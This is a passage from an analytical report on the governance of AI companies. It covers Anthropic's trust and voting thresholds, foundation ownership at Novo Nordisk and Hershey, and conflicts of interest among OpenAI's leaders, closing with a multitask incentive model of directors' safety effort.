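If it did count, nobody could reach 85% without the founders, who would start with 50.1% and need about 70% of everyone else's votes. If it did not count, the founders could probably still keep the trust alive with modest help from employees, because holders of just over 15% could do so. The founders own about 1.7 billion Class A shares. A Public Benefit Fund that Anthropic set up holds 846.8 million shares, which Lichtenberg puts at about 5% of the company, so there must be roughly 17 billion shares in all. The founders therefore own about a tenth of the company, and a larger part of its voting stock because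 Class N shares don't vote.

That influence may fade as the founders honor their pledges to give away most of their equity, but perhaps more slowly than their holdings shrink. Rijo found that two charities have given Dario Amodei, the chief executive, irrevocable authority to vote their Anthropic shares.

This weakens one argument for the trust. Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because investors can end the trust, as Fortune (2026) reports. They wrote before the full terms were public. An investor who hoped to use the failsafe in an ordinary dispute would now need almost every other voting stockholder to agree, and many small stockholders never vote.

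An 85% majority could still help against trustees who made an obvious and disastrous mistake. Suppose the trustees became convinced that every advanced model was too dangerous to sell and chose directors who shut down the business. Founders, employees and funds would all lose heavily, most of them would probably think the mission had suffered too, and they might well reach 85%. They would be much less likely to reach it over a six-month delay that half of them thought wise. The failsafe is therefore better suited to removing trustees who have plainly gone wrong than to punishing those who have made an unpopular decision, which is roughly what its designers said they wanted.

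### Who can correct the trustees

Apart from the power to end the trust, the most regular influence on a trustee comes from the other trustees. Morley and colleagues argue that one-year terms make trustees face frequent evaluation by their peers. An annual vote makes it easy to drop someone who misses meetings, but it is less likely to correct a mistake that the voters have also made. In a group of five, trustees also have obvious reasons to avoid criticizing one another.

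Anthropic's managers have a softer kind of influence, because the trustees must hear their views on candidates before each appointment. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' part in selecting the original trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. The consultation rule raises the same doubt about later trustees. Over several years, trustees who wanted good relations with the company might stop considering candidates whom the chief executive disliked.

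A court can make trustees follow the trust agreement, but only if someone with the right to enforce it brings a case. According to Sharma, that right belongs to any voting trustee, the company, the holder of the Class F share (the founders acting together), and some other stockholders. Those stockholders must have held, alone or as a group, at least 10% of the relevant voting shares continuously for a year, and must stay above that level until the case ends. The 10% calculation excludes the Class F share and any shares that trustees own.

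At the offering price of $83, a holding of that size would cost about $100 billion, depending on how many shares carry votes. Suing the directors requires shares worth only $2 million, so it is far cheaper than suing the trustees who chose them. A high threshold protects trustees from investors who want to harass them over a bad quarter, but it also shuts out a pension fund or campaign group that thinks the trustees have neglected safety.

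The founders do not have this difficulty, since four of the seven could presumably have the Class F holder sue, but they are among the people the trust is supposed to restrain. A single trustee who believed that colleagues were ignoring the agreement could also go to court. This may be the most useful right on the list, because it lets someone with inside knowledge act alone, without a fortune or the company's permission.

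Even so, a lawsuit can correct only a breach of the trust's terms. Trustees have probably complied with those terms even if they read the evidence and choose poorly, or raise no objection for years because they trust the managers. Nobody outside the trust can dismiss them for either failure, and members of the public have no right to sue.

The public would also struggle to notice such a failure. Anthropic must now publish a great deal as a listed company, but loops noted before the listing that the trust itself had no duty to make public filings. A short annual statement would help without exposing trade secrets. It could record how often the trustees met, what information the company had refused them, and whether they had approved a risk report.

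### Appointments and vacancies

Of the original five trustees, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remains. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, was the first to leave, in December 2023, to avoid a possible conflict with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 for a government job and now serves on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson have also left, as has Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar who joined later and whose knowledge of international affairs Shah had praised when Anthropic announced his appointment.

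Shah now serves on the trust with Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment in July, and Stubbs joined in October (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The fifth seat was empty when the company filed to go public.

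Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. That description is fair. Bernanke knows how institutions fail in a crisis, and Stubbs has advised the government on technical aspects of national security, but nobody now on the trust has Christiano's experience of alignment research. Trustees can hire experts if the company gives them the resources, but they would still have to decide whom to believe when Anthropic's researchers disagreed with outsiders.

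The trust has been slow to use its main power, which is to appoint directors. Under the schedule journalists reported in 2024, it could have chosen three of the five directors from that November. Anthropic did not announce a majority of trust-appointed directors until April 14, 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, joined the board. The majority lasted about five weeks, until Jay Kreps, a technology executive the trust had appointed, resigned in May. His seat was still empty at the end of October.

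This left three directors from the trust and three elected by stockholders. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing let the chief executive break a tie as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. The trustees' failure to fill a seat therefore gave Dario Amodei the deciding vote in any even split for at least five months. The delay may have had a good explanation, such as a search for someone with the right expertise. But the trustees ought to treat the loss of the majority as urgent, because the trust exists to provide one.

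The directors the trust chose hold important posts. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, is the lead independent director. Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, make up the board's safety and risk committee, KSL reports. loops infers that the trust chose Liddell because stockholders had already filled the other seats. All three have run large organizations, which should help them question managers, though none made a career in AI research.

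No disagreement between the trustees and Anthropic's managers has become public. The two sides may agree, since the trustees believed in the mission when they took the job and the managers say that they do too. Trustees may also have changed decisions through private conversations, or they may have accepted whatever managers told them. The public record fits all of these explanations equally well, and the trust has never had to show that it can prevail in a dispute with managers.

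### If the trust replaced directors to slow a release

A stock market listing makes such a fight more likely. ABC News, in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), predicted that pressure to deliver profits would test the company's commitment to its mission. Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model in a month and a competitor is about to release a similar one. The managers consider the risks acceptable, but the trustees have seen the test results and want three more months of work on safeguards. All seven board seats are full, and most directors support the managers.

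The trustees would presumably first try to persuade the directors, because advising the board is part of their job. If the managers' risk report relied heavily on the danger from competitors' models, the trustees could block the release under the policy by withholding their approval. Otherwise they would have to change the board.

The trustees could dismiss three of their four directors without anyone's approval and elect replacements. Finding three qualified people in a month would be difficult, since the trust took more than five months to fill one vacancy. If it succeeded, the new directors would still need a fourth vote. If the designated director agreed with them, the board could order the delay by four votes to three, without any appointment or removal that the nominating committee could refuse.

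If the designated director supported the managers, the trustees would have to remove that person too. Voting for a release is not misconduct, so the nominating committee could refuse the removal and let the employees decide. The trustees would then have to explain themselves to several thousand people who know the technology well. That could be an advantage because, unlike OpenAI's directors in 2023, the trustees could show the staff their evidence before the vote. But the chief executive would make the opposite case to the same people, who would know what a delay might do to the value of their shares.

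The founders could not dismiss the trustees or use their 50.1% to restore the old directors, but they could still make the dispute very damaging. Dario Amodei might refuse to stay under the new board, and other leaders might leave with him. The founders could also sue, claiming that the trustees had ignored stockholders' interests, which the trust's purpose requires them to weigh. This would be hard to prove about a three-month delay supported by evidence, and the delay might end before a judge ruled.

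Public stockholders could sell their shares and complain. Those who bought in the November 2026 offering could not meet the one-year requirement for enforcing the trust agreement until November 2027. Ending the trust would require the 85% majority, which would be nearly impossible to assemble in time.

Amazon and Google would have no vote on their Class N shares, but they supply Anthropic with money and computing power. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the published contracts. If delaying a model made Anthropic miss a target, the delay could therefore cost it far more than the lost sales. Anthropic would also have to keep paying for computing power during the delay, and its commitments stood at $895.4 billion in the early-November amendment to its stock market filing, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m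 Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

Sharma recommends that boards work out the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve a launch. Anthropic looks able to afford such a delay. It had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz calculates that it has $131 billion on hand, more than seven times that revenue. Customers would also keep paying for the older models. A delay would hurt the company, but managers would struggle to argue that it would be ruinous.

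The trustees could not be sure of getting the delay even after winning every vote. Directors have to use their own judgment, so the new ones might study the evidence and decide the managers were right. If they did order the delay, the chief executive would have to obey or risk dismissal.

The trustees would do better to settle the matter earlier. Directors who know the trust is willing to replace them have a reason to take its concerns seriously before they vote. That threat will be believable only if the trustees have candidates ready and have filled the designated seat with someone willing to oppose the founders. They have to do both while relations with the company are still good, even though neither step will seem necessary then.

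## Companies owned by foundations: Novo Nordisk and Hershey

In 2025, the foundation that controls the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk replaced the company's directors in a dispute, which Anthropic's trustees have never had to do. The foundation had a new chair and vice chair ready to propose on the day the disagreement became public. In the United States, a charitable trust has long controlled the Hershey chocolate company. The people who run the foundation and the trust choose their own successors, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's guardians do, but public officials have supervised both for decades.

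### How the Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the company

In Danish law, an enterprise foundation is a body that owns or runs a business and has no owners itself. The founder gives up the assets permanently, and an independent board manages them for the purposes in the foundation's charter. The brewer Carlsberg also belongs to such a foundation.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which dates from 1924, says it owns more than 25% of Novo Nordisk's shares and holds more than 70% of the votes through its investment company, Novo Holdings (Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025). The percentages differ because Novo Nordisk has two classes of stock, and the class that the public can buy carries far fewer votes per share. The foundation can therefore choose all of the company's directors except those whom employees elect.

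Fried and Reiter list the four objectives in the foundation's charter. The foundation must provide a stable basis for the commercial and research activities of Novo Nordisk and related firms. Its other three objectives are to support medical research, diabetes care at Danish research hospitals, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes. Much of the money for these three comes from the company's profits.

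### What the Danish authority can do

A 2014 law, Lovtidende's *Lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde*, sets the rules for these foundations and makes the Danish Business Authority, a government agency, their supervisor. As passed, it gave the authority the following powers.

| Subject | What the authority can do |
|---|---|
| Information | Demand whatever it needs from the foundation or its auditor |
| Investigations | Appoint investigators and charge the foundation for them |
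| Directors | Remove a director who is bankrupt, has acted in a way unworthy of the post or has proved unfit for it |
| Vacancies | Fill a seat if the foundation does not fill it as the charter requires |
| Pay | Cut board pay that exceeds what is usual for the work or what the foundation can afford |
| Grants | Order the board to give away more or less if the present amount risks breaching the charter |
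| Charter | Allow or refuse any change proposed by the board |
| Extraordinary steps | Allow or refuse a step that could endanger the foundation or its ability to follow its charter |

Changing a foundation's purpose also requires the consent of a second agency, the Department of Civil Affairs, even if the charter gives the board a right to amend it.

Unlike an American attorney general, the Danish authority can remove a director without going to court. It can also learn about trouble without waiting for a scandal. Every foundation must have its annual accounts audited, and the auditor must report a significant breach of the law or the charter to the authority at once, unless the board corrects it immediately. An auditor who leaves early must tell the authority why. If the authority doubts the accounts, it can appoint a second auditor at the foundation's expense.

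The law partly separates a foundation from its company. The company's management may not appoint the foundation's directors, and the foundation's chair needs the authority's consent to be an executive of the company. But the chair may also chair the company's board.

Most of these powers are meant for serious failures. The authority checks whether directors follow the law and the charter, but it does not run the business. A director who takes bribes is plainly unworthy of the post, but one who backs the wrong drug after careful discussion has probably done nothing that would justify removal.

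### A code that boards must follow or explain

Denmark relies on a governance code, written by a Committee on Foundation Governance, to deal with conduct that is unwise but legal. Each year the board must report whether it follows each recommendation and, if it doesn't, explain why and say what it does instead. The report goes in the annual accounts or on the foundation's website, and the authority can order a board to produce it.

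The law firm HjulmandKaptain's guide *Recommendations on Professional Foundations Management* explains that departing from the code is not a breach and brings no immediate penalty. But a board with poor reasons for departing from it can expect questions from the authority and perhaps an order. The code recommends that the board assess the contributions of the chair and each member every year. It also recommends fixed pay for members, according to the reporting form of Bygningsfonden Den Blå Planet, a foundation connected with a Danish aquarium. The committee last adjusted its recommendations around the start of 2025 (Moalem Weitemeyer's *New Recommendations On Foundation Governance (Commercial Foundations)* (2025)).

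A board can still satisfy this system with a bland sentence about its "special circumstances". But the system has an advantage over OpenAI's annual report because a Danish board doesn't choose the questions. Readers can compare its answers with last year's and with those of other foundations, and can easily spot a missing answer.

### How the foundation replaced Novo Nordisk's board

By the summer of 2025, sales of Novo Nordisk's weight-loss drug Wegovy were disappointing, and the company had appointed a new chief executive, Mike Doustdar. The foundation and the company's board then disagreed about who should oversee him. The board wanted to add a few directors with particular skills and keep most of the others, but the foundation wanted a much larger change.

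On October 21 the company announced that its board and the foundation had failed to agree. The chair, Helge Lund, said the board had taken into account the foundation's "control of the majority of votes" and would call a stockholder meeting (Novo Nordisk (2025)). Lund, the vice chair and five independent directors decided not to stand again. The chief executive of Novo Holdings and four directors elected by employees stayed. On November 14, stockholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen as chair and several other new directors (Novo Nordisk (2025)).

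Sørensen already chaired the foundation and had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive from 2000 to 2016. The foundation said he would serve for two or three years, support the new managers and find a successor. He gave up the chair of Novo Holdings but kept his post at the foundation. He told investors that the foundation did not want to be so closely involved in the long term (BioSpace's *Novo Foundation replaces pharma’s board, revealing deep divisions over leadership*).

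The change took 24 days from the announcement, and nobody reversed it. OpenAI's directors lost their fight in five days in 2023, although they also had the formal power to win. The Novo Nordisk Foundation had several advantages. It supported the chief executive instead of dismissing him, so managers and staff had little reason to rebel. It gave its reasons, named its candidates and let the old directors explain their side. Like other investors, it also wanted sales to recover.

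The law allowed Sørensen to hold both posts because chairing a company's board is not an executive job. But the change removed most of the independent directors who might have questioned the foundation's judgment. It also put Sørensen in charge of a board that he is supposed to oversee as chair of the foundation that controls the company, so he will have to judge his own work if the recovery fails.

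Majken Schultz, who chairs the Carlsberg Foundation, said the affair had confirmed her foundation's decision to go in the opposite direction (Kongskov, 2026, *Carlsberg-ejers forperson om Rebiens træk*). She added that the company needs to understand any "red lines" the foundation has. Kasper Meisner Nielsen, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, warned in the same article that the episode could hurt foreign investors' view of listed companies that Danish foundations own.

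### The Hershey sale that Pennsylvania stopped

Milton Hershey set up a trust in 1909 to pay for a boarding school for disadvantaged children. The trust's board also controls the chocolate company. In 2002 the trust owned about a third of the company's shares and had 77% of the votes. Hershey stock made up 57% of the trust's $5.8 billion in assets, so a bad decade for the company could have seriously hurt the school.

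*Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) describes in detail what happened when the trustees tried to reduce that risk. In December 2001, the office of Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, had reportedly urged them to diversify, though it had not recommended selling the company. On July 25, 2002, the Wall Street Journal revealed that the trustees planned to sell the trust's controlling stake. Hershey's stock rose from $62.50 to $78.30 in a day.

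Residents and workers in the town of Hershey feared that a buyer would close plants, and organized a campaign called "Derail the Sale". Fisher, who was running for governor, opposed the sale, as did Ed Rendell, the opponent who went on to beat him. Fisher asked a court to stop the trustees, arguing that "the public is the ultimate beneficiary of all charitable trusts" (Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey’s Trust*). The court temporarily blocked the sale. In September the trustees gave up, even though the chewing gum maker Wrigley had wanted to buy the company for $12.5 billion (Fortune (2016)), and the stock fell to $65.

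Klick and Sitkoff used these price movements to estimate what the intervention cost. They calculated how the stock would normally have moved with the market and attributed the rest of the movement to news of the sale. They estimated that the announcement raised the company's value by more than 25% and the cancellation lowered it by nearly 12%. They put the loss to all stockholders at roughly $2.7 billion. The trust's share was about $850 million, which was 15% of its value and equal to $62,000 for each of the company's workers. Capital Research Center's *Milton’s Bittersweet Legacy* wrongly gives the $2.7 billion as the school's loss.

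The $850 million is a reasonable estimate of what the school gave up, though it rests on one company and a few days of trading. Klick and Sitkoff's treatment of the whole $2.7 billion as a loss to society is less convincing. A buyer might pay more because it expects to save money by closing plants, and some of that gain would come at the expense of workers and the town, whose losses stock prices do not measure.

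Still, Fisher was supposed to protect a trust for children, and he mainly defended a town. Klick and Sitkoff attribute this to politics. Both candidates for governor opposed the sale, which suggests that each thought supporting it would lose him too many votes. Hershey's residents could vote in that election, unlike the children at the school. California's attorney general faces a similar temptation to put voters ahead of the charity's beneficiaries in overseeing OpenAI.

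Fisher acted within weeks and won, although the usual worry is that attorneys general will do too little. But nobody could easily challenge his idea of the public interest. The trustees could have kept fighting him in court, but only by defying the official who supervised them. When the school's alumni association later tried to challenge the trust over another matter, a court refused to let it act as a "shadow board".

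### Three settlements with Hershey's trustees

Pennsylvania's attorneys general spent much of the next 14 years dealing with the trustees' conduct. A 2003 settlement was meant to limit self-dealing. In 2011 a former board member, Robert Reese, accused the board of financial irregularities. The resulting investigation ended in a 2013 agreement that limited trustees' pay and the number of related posts one person could hold, but imposed no penalties (Nonprofit Issues' *New PA Attorney General Settles with Hershey Trust Trustees*). Critics said that questionable spending continued after both settlements, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Critics Question Whether AG Office Demands Will Reform Hershey Trust* (2016).

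In 2016 the attorney general's office investigated whether the trust had kept the 2013 agreement. The settlement that followed was much more specific than that agreement. The office's press release, which FOX43 published as *Office of Attorney General reaches agreement with Hershey Trust Company* (2016), lists the settlement's main terms.

| Subject | Terms of the 2016 settlement |
|---|---|
| Length of service | Ten years at most, with a possible extension of one year |
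| Departures | Three named trustees to leave by the end of 2016, and two more by the end of 2017 |
| Basic pay | $110,000 a year, rising only with the cost of living |
| Pay for those also on the board of the chocolate company or its sister resort company | No more than $80,000 for the trust work |
| Extra pay | Up to $30,000 for the chair and $10,000 for heads of committees |
| Overlap | No more than three trustees on the chocolate company's board at once |
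| New trustees | 30 days' notice to the attorney general, with the candidate's résumé and any ties to current trustees |
| Property deals above $250,000 | 30 days' notice to the attorney general |
| Evaluation | A yearly review of each trustee's performance |

The board also grew from ten members to 13. With one recent resignation, that left nine seats to fill, according to Fortune (2016). The attorney general's office had forced a change in most of the board without asking a judge to remove anyone. But the remaining trustees would elect the new members, and the office could only comment on a candidate or go to court.

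These terms are easy to check. An official can tell whether a trustee has served 11 years or received $150,000, but whether a trustee has kept a promise to avoid conflicts of interest is open to dispute. The state needed three settlements in 13 years, which also suggests that an agreement achieves little if nobody checks it and trustees face no penalty for breaking it.

Attorney General Kathleen Kane, whose office supervised the trust, had lost her law license while under indictment, and soon after the settlement she was convicted and resigned (Nonprofit Issues' *PA OAG Reaches New Agreement With Trustees of Hershey School*). Career lawyers in the office's charities section had handled the case, and the agreement stayed in force after she left. A supervisor with permanent specialist staff depends less on whoever holds the office.

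### Whether foundation-owned companies do better

Economic theory suggests that companies owned by foundations should perform badly, because nobody on the foundation's board gets rich if the company does well, and no outsider can buy the company and replace its managers. Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has spent much of his career testing that prediction.

In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), Thomsen and Caspar Rose compared the risk-adjusted stock returns, accounting profits and market valuations of companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange. Foundation-owned companies did at least as well as the others.

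Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues studied time horizons across a wider set of Danish companies in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018). They found that foundations rarely sold their stakes, and that foundation-owned companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. Supporters of foundation ownership often cite a figure from this line of research that such companies have about a 60% chance of lasting 40 years, compared with about 10% for others.

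The survival gap probably exaggerates the benefit of foundation ownership. A founder is more likely to set up a foundation for a business that is already profitable and stable. Many ordinary companies also disappear because someone buys them, often at a good price, which doesn't necessarily mean they failed. A foundation may refuse to sell or have a charter that prevents it. Researchers can compare firms of similar size in the same industry, but they can't easily measure how promising a company was when its founder gave it away.

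The results on returns are more useful, because they contradict the prediction that companies without profit-seeking owners must do badly. They do not show that a foundation would improve the average company. Klick and Sitkoff partly avoid the selection problem by comparing Hershey with itself, and they find that investors thought the company was worth much more without the trust in control. The difference may come partly from the trust and partly from what a particular buyer hoped to gain.

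Henry Hansmann and Thomsen studied 113 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008 to find out which foundation-owned companies do best, and that study led to *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021). They measured "managerial distance", roughly how separate the foundation's board is from the people running the company. Companies with more distance tended to be more profitable. The researchers favor the explanation that a more distant board judges the company by its results, as an outside owner would, instead of defending its managers. Another possible explanation is that well-run foundations are more likely to keep their boards separate from the companies' managers.

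By this measure Novo Nordisk moved in the wrong direction in 2025, at least for a few years. The OpenAI Foundation has even less distance from the company, with nine of the Foundation's 11 directors on the company's board. Although the Foundation is not supposed to maximize profit, the reasoning also applies to safety, because directors who approved a risky plan on one board will find it hard to criticize it on the other.

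### How far the comparison with AI holds

Fried and Reiter argue that neither company should reassure OpenAI's investors. Hershey's trustees have a duty to obtain money for the school, and the directors they elect must put stockholders first. Most of the Novo Nordisk Foundation's objectives likewise depend on steady profits. The mission at each company is therefore "downstream of commercial success". OpenAI's mission, by contrast, could require it to abandon a profitable product. Fried and Reiter draw on the legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, who distinguish companies that a nonprofit owns for income from those it controls for a social purpose.

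This is mostly right, though investors in such companies give something up. When the Hershey trust called off the 2002 sale, the company's other stockholders lost the chance to sell at a takeover price. Fortune reported that the trust also blocked a possible tie-up with the British confectioner Cadbury in 2007. In December 2024 an analyst thought there was a "distinct possibility" that the trust would sell at some price, partly because its new leaders had been looking at ways to diversify (BNN Bloomberg's *What is the Hershey Trust and why can it block takeover deals* (2024)). But these are disagreements about how and when to make money.

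The comparison is also weak on protecting the public, for a reason Fried and Reiter do not stress. When Novo Nordisk develops a drug, medicines regulators examine the trial results and can block its sale. The foundation therefore doesn't have to be the last protection against a dangerous product, and the Danish Business Authority doesn't have to judge whether the foundation was careful enough. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee does much of what a regulator does for medicines. Decades of peaceful foundation ownership are therefore weak evidence of how guardians behave when safety and profit conflict.

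The Novo Nordisk and Hershey cases are more useful as examples of how to supervise trustees. Trustees with any mission can overpay themselves, stay too long or hire their friends, and the Danish and Pennsylvanian remedies would work at an AI company. California could ask for 30 days' notice of each candidate for the OpenAI Foundation's board, with a list of the candidate's ties to the company and to sitting directors. In July 2026 that would have given officials time to ask about two new directors whose companies are significant OpenAI customers. A term limit would also help, provided that a public official or the original charter sets it, since an owner could otherwise use it to remove its critics, as the owner of Ben & Jerry's did.

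The Danish auditor's duty to report may be the most valuable tool to copy. The outside assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic work under agreements that restrict what they can disclose. A law could require an assessor to tell a public authority immediately about any serious breach of a developer's safety policy and, if the assessment ended early, to explain why. The report could stay confidential, so the company could not object that it would reveal secrets to rivals. Companies might respond by showing assessors less, so the authority would also need Denmark's power to appoint its own investigator at the company's expense.

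A governance code would be cheaper and could start sooner. An independent committee could ask every mission-controlled developer the same questions each year: how many staff work only for the guardians, whether the guardians record their reasons for approving a release, and how many guardians also sit on the company's board. The code could not make a board answer if it was determined to say nothing. But if a developer had to explain the same gap every year, an attorney general or the developer's own employees would have something specific to ask about.

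Denmark's power to remove unfit directors is harder to copy. It works where a professional agency applies narrow tests to foundations whose purposes rarely divide the public. An elected official with the same power over an AI company might use it against guardians who had delayed a popular product or threatened local jobs, and the Hershey sale shows how strong public pressure can be. In the United States, the courts should probably keep the power to remove directors, even though they are slower.

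Danish law also has the advantage of covering foundations because they control businesses, whether or not their purposes are charitable. American attorneys general supervise OpenAI's Foundation only because it is a charity, and Anthropic's trust is not one. A state that wanted to supervise both could write a law for any self-perpetuating body that controls a large AI developer. The law would have to define control by the power to choose directors, since Anthropic's trust has no financial stake in the company.

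## Directors' pay, conflicts of interest and rewards for serving the mission

Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's trustees are not allowed to own the company's stock directly. Indirect holdings are probably harmless. Index funds will presumably buy shares in a listed company of Anthropic's size, so a trustee with an ordinary pension may come to own a few through them.

The prospect of a job at the company is a bigger temptation. Kahn reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing public suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with managers beforehand. But a trustee who might want a senior post at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who would appoint them, even if trustees are banned from owning stock. A waiting period of a year or two between leaving the trust and joining the company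 would help.

### What the companies pay and what directors may own

According to Rijo, Anthropic filed its terms for directors' pay and its equity plans as exhibits to its registration statement. Directors of listed companies often receive stock. If the directors whom the trust appoints receive it too, they will acquire the same financial interest that the trust is meant to balance.

OpenAI's nonprofit must list its directors' pay in a public tax return, though the return can appear almost 11 months after the end of the year it covers. The 2023 return listed chief executive Sam Altman's pay as $76,001. OpenAI's operating company has no similar duty until it sells stock to the public.

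When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it announced that only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in that arm, and that only directors without stakes could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The 2025 restructuring agreements are more flexible. According to Not For Private Gain, they require conflict-of-interest policies and committees of independent directors for audit, pay and nominations, but let the company's board decide who is independent.

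Altman, who sits on the board, says he owns no OpenAI stock directly. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he confirmed in court having an indirect interest through the startup investor Y Combinator. He also testified that he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million at the start. His other investments considerably weaken the safeguard that his lack of direct equity seemed for years to provide, namely that he would not get rich if OpenAI put profit first.

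### Altman's stakes in OpenAI's business partners

During the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Musk's lawyer showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The table lists those whose value is public, along with Reddit, whose shares Altman had sold by then.

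| Company | Business | Altman's stake |
|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy | Nuclear fusion | $1.7 billion |
| Stripe | Financial software | $633 million |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-aging drugs | $258 million |
| Cerebras | AI chips | $3.2 million |
| Reddit | Social media | More than $600 million when it listed in 2024 |

Altman's most important conflict of interest involves Helion. He owns about a third of the company and chaired its board from 2015 until March 2026. According to GeekWire, he testified that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI goes to securing energy and computing power. In late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for the deal. The companies signed a first agreement on future power supplies in 2024 and another in March 2026, though Altman said OpenAI had never bought or received any power from Helion.

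The House Oversight Committee (2026), citing press reports, wrote that Altman had also proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion. The deal would have valued Helion at roughly $35 billion, more than six times its earlier valuation. OpenAI would have bought less than 2% of the company, and Altman's stake would have been worth more than $10 billion on paper. The price might have been fair if Helion's technology works, but no company has yet shown that fusion can produce power commercially, so a board would have little to check the price against.

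Altman told the court that he was recused "on both sides" of the 2024 Helion agreement, meaning that he stayed out of the decision, and that he did not sign it. A Helion spokesperson said that Altman had recused himself from a potential deal with OpenAI and had left Helion's board so that the companies could explore partnerships. On Reddit, Altman said that OpenAI's board had asked him to take part in the talks because he knew the most about the matter, that other people were in the room and that the board would approve the final terms.

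These are ordinary precautions, and Delaware law generally protects a deal with a director's own company if informed directors with no stake in it approve it. But when asked what recusal covered, Altman said "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". By then, someone has already chosen the partner and decided how to present the options. Staff who evaluate a supplier also know whether their chief executive owns a third of it. According to press reports quoted by the House committee, some OpenAI employees avoided an internal discussion of the Helion investment for fear their comments might end up in court.

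His colleagues may share his interests too. The committee wrote that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, holds stakes in two startups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026) reports that Brockman's OpenAI stake would put him on the Forbes list of the world's richest people. OpenAI's success therefore matters far more to him than Helion's, but he is still a poor choice to assess a deal from which Altman has withdrawn.

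### Cerebras, Sierra and the official inquiries

OpenAI is spending more with Cerebras than with Helion. Reuters puts the Cerebras computing deal at $10 billion, and the *OpenAI Report Card*, written by campaigners, puts it at $20 billion. But Altman's $3.2 million stake in Cerebras is less than a thousandth of his estimated $4 billion fortune, and it is hard to believe that it influenced him much. Citing trial evidence, the *Report Card* says that Brockman and Adam D'Angelo, an OpenAI director, also own Cerebras shares. If so, D'Angelo's holding may matter more than Altman's, because OpenAI relies on its other directors to judge a deal when the chief executive steps aside.

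Bret Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, also runs Sierra, a company that sells AI customer-service agents. OpenAI counts Sierra as a "Frontier Partner", according to the *Report Card*, and Sierra would gain from better prices or earlier access to OpenAI's models. The partnership makes Taylor a less convincing judge of other people's conflicts, though it isn't evidence that he sought either advantage. The evidence shows that OpenAI's leaders had interests on both sides of several deals, but not that OpenAI paid too much, so the *Report Card* goes too far in calling these dealings "a pattern of self-dealing".

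An official inquiry could establish whether it did. On May 8 the House committee asked Altman for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015. It also asked for a briefing on the audit committee that the board reportedly set up to review such conflicts after he returned in 2023. The House committee wanted to know whether companies use charitable money to inflate the value of startups in which their leaders own shares. On May 12, ten Republican attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public stock sales, to scrutinize OpenAI's documents before its planned listing. The commission declined to comment to Reuters.

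When a leader has a large stake in a supplier, the audit committee could go beyond recording a recusal and appoint a separate team, obtain competing bids and publish the price. Selling the stake would resolve the conflict more fully, but shares in a private fusion company are hard to sell.

### How paying for one task can reduce another

These investments affect decisions about safety as well as purchasing. Someone who owns a large part of an energy company gains when AI companies build faster, even if they own no OpenAI stock. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) sets out economists' standard way to analyze how such rewards change behavior.

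Holmström and Milgrom considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which are easy to measure. If a school pays teachers for higher test scores, for example, they will spend more time on test practice and less on encouraging curiosity or clear thinking, which the tests don't capture. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete with it for attention. In some cases a fixed salary works best.

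A small example makes the mechanism visible. Suppose a director chooses an amount of commercial effort, x, and an amount of safety effort, y, so as to make this sum as large as possible:

b·x + m·y − x²/2 − y²/2 − g·x·y

Here b is the pay for each unit of commercial effort and m is the director's own concern for safety, which nobody pays for. The squared terms mean that each kind of effort becomes more tiring as the director does more of it. The last term means that, if g is above zero, work on one task also makes work on the other more tiring.

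The director adds effort to each task until the burden of one more unit equals its benefit, so x = b − g·y and y = m − g·x. Solving these equations gives y = (m − g·b)/(1 − g²), so safety effort (y) falls as commercial pay (b) rises. In the table, g is 0.5.

| Commercial reward (b) | Safety reward (m) | Commercial effort (x) | Safety effort (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
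| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.67 | 0.67 |

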